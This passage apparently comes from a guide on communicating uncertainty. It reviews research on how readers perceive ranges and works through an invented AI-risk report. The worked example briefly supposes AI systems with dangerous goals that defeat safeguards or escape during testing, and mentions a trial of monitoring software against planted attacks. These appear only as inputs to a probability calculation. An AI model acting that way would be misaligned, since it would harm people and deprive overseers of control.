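Readers also seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, it did not change how uncertain people found the figure. A reader might therefore treat "10% (9–11%)" and "10% (1–40%)" in much the same way. An author with a very wide range should explain in a sentence what it means for the decision, for example that the risk could be too small to justify a new law or large enough to justify a ban.

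Recent reviews mostly agree that reporting a range does little harm. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the experiments found no effect. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report imprecise data*, 27 of the 28 used fictitious news texts, so they can't show how people react to a real report about a danger that frightens them.

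An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected that communicating uncertainty would lower people's trust in evidence that fitted their beliefs and raise their trust in evidence that didn't. They concluded that the effect does depend on this fit. If this carries over to AI, an uncertainty range around a high estimate might annoy people who are already worried and reassure people who aren't. But van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration.

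The kind of uncertainty reported also affects how readers respond. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge made information very slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09). Reporting disagreement among experts didn't affect credibility but slightly worsened readers' attitudes (*d* = −0.12). Reporting error ranges and similar technical uncertainty also slightly worsened attitudes (*d* = −0.15).

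People may trust sources less when they contradict each other than when their information is ambiguous. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment about a medicine in which people gave sources an average credibility rating of 49 when the information was ambiguous and 38 when the sources contradicted each other, a difference of half a standard deviation. The gap was almost as large when the sources were doctors. An author who labels a band "disagreement among reviewers" might therefore lose some readers' trust. It may help to say what the reviewers disagreed about, but the possible loss of trust isn't a reason to change the label.

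Reporting uncertainty may also make some people less willing to act. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports trials in Norway and the United States about wearing glasses as protection against COVID-19. Participants who saw a margin of error were less likely to say they would wear them. This is a sensible response to learning that the glasses might not work, and it is a problem only for an author whose main aim is to persuade.

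*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) notes that people may respond better to a narrow range than to a wide one, for instance when deciding whether to rely on someone else's estimate. Authors who want approval may therefore be tempted to report narrower ranges. Most people's ranges are already too narrow, so narrowing them further to please readers will make the error worse.

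### Whether readers treat every value as equally likely

A reader who sees "5% to 18%" might think that every number in between is equally likely, that the middle is most likely, or even that the truth is near one end. In 2015 Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported three studies of how people interpret the values inside a range. Interpretations varied widely, and in much the same way whether the range was around a probability or some other quantity. People who were good with numbers were more likely to think the middle values were the most probable. Adding a best estimate made this interpretation more common, and simple graphs reduced the disagreement.

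Readers may also interpret a range according to what they already believe. Van der Bles and colleagues cite later research in which people's views on climate change or American gun laws affected how they pictured the values inside a range. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might remember only the 5%, while someone frightened of it might remember only the 18%. A clear best estimate leaves less room for such selective readings.

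### A worked report

In this invented example, a research group has built a model of AI risk and adjusted the result. In a first draft, the group writes: "Our model puts the risk of an AI disaster at 9.79%, with an uncertainty range of 5–18%. There is considerable uncertainty about this figure." The table compares this draft with a better version.

| Part of the report | Poor version | Repaired version |
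|---|---|---|
| Event | "An AI disaster" | AI systems acting against their developers' instructions cause at least $1 trillion of damage within 12 months |
| Date | None | Before 1 January 2041, as estimated on 1 October 2026 |
| Assumed policy | None | Governments keep their present rules, and companies test new systems about as carefully as they do now |
| Best estimate | 9.79% | 10% |
| Band | "Uncertainty range of 5–18%" | 5% to 18%. We think there is an 80% chance that our own estimate will be in this range on 1 October 2028 |
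| Model result | Presented as 9.79% | 7% |
| Adjustment | None mentioned | Up 3 points, because the model covers only systems that companies release, and one could escape during testing |
| What would change it | "Considerable uncertainty" | A trial in 2027 of the software that companies use to catch misbehaving AI. If it misses most planted attacks, we expect to move to about 16%, and otherwise to about 7% |

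"An AI disaster" could mean anything from a stock-market crash to human extinction. With the repaired wording, two people who disagree today should be able to agree in 2041 about whether the event happened. The report should also give the date of the estimate, so that a reader in 2030 knows it doesn't include four years of news.

The policy assumption makes the 10% a conditional probability. Beard and colleagues generally treat published risk estimates as assuming "business as usual", in which people keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. They suspect this overstates future risk, because people may invent better safeguards or pass better laws. If the research group expects governments to tighten the rules, its overall estimate may be below 10%, and it could report that number too.

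The draft's largest mistake is to credit the model with a number that the model didn't produce. The model has four stages. Companies release systems capable of this much damage (70%), some of the systems have dangerous goals (50%), safeguards fail to stop them (40%), and the damage reaches $1 trillion (50%). Together these give:

0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 7%

The group then allowed for an escape during testing, which it thought had a 3% chance of causing the disaster if the modelled route didn't:

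7% + 93% × 3% = 9.79%

A reader who thinks such an escape is impossible can go back to 7%, and one who gives it a 10% chance can replace the 3% and get 16.3%. The draft gives neither reader a way to do this. The 3% was a rough guess, so the digits after the decimal point belong in an appendix with the calculation.

The band has the same limits in both versions, but the draft doesn't say what they measure. If the group also asked reviewers for estimates, it can report those in a separate sentence.

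In the experiments, vague sentences like the draft's closing remark about "considerable uncertainty" lowered trust. The remark also doesn't tell readers what to watch for. ODNI wants analysts to name, where appropriate, developments that would change their judgements, and the repaired version names the 2027 trial. The group gives the trial a one-third chance of going badly, so the weighted average of the two possible revised estimates is 10%, as it should be. ODNI also requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from the previous one. If the group reports 16% next time, it should say whether the trial was the reason.

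Most people will read only a summary. The group could write: "If today's rules stay in place, we think there is about a 10% chance that AI systems acting against their developers' instructions will do at least $1 trillion of damage in a single year before 2041, and a 90% chance that they won't. In two years, our estimate will probably still be between 5% and 18%." Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both chances because people react differently to a chance of dying and the matching chance of surviving. A newspaper may well cut the second sentence, so the event, the date and the assumption about the rules all belong in the first.
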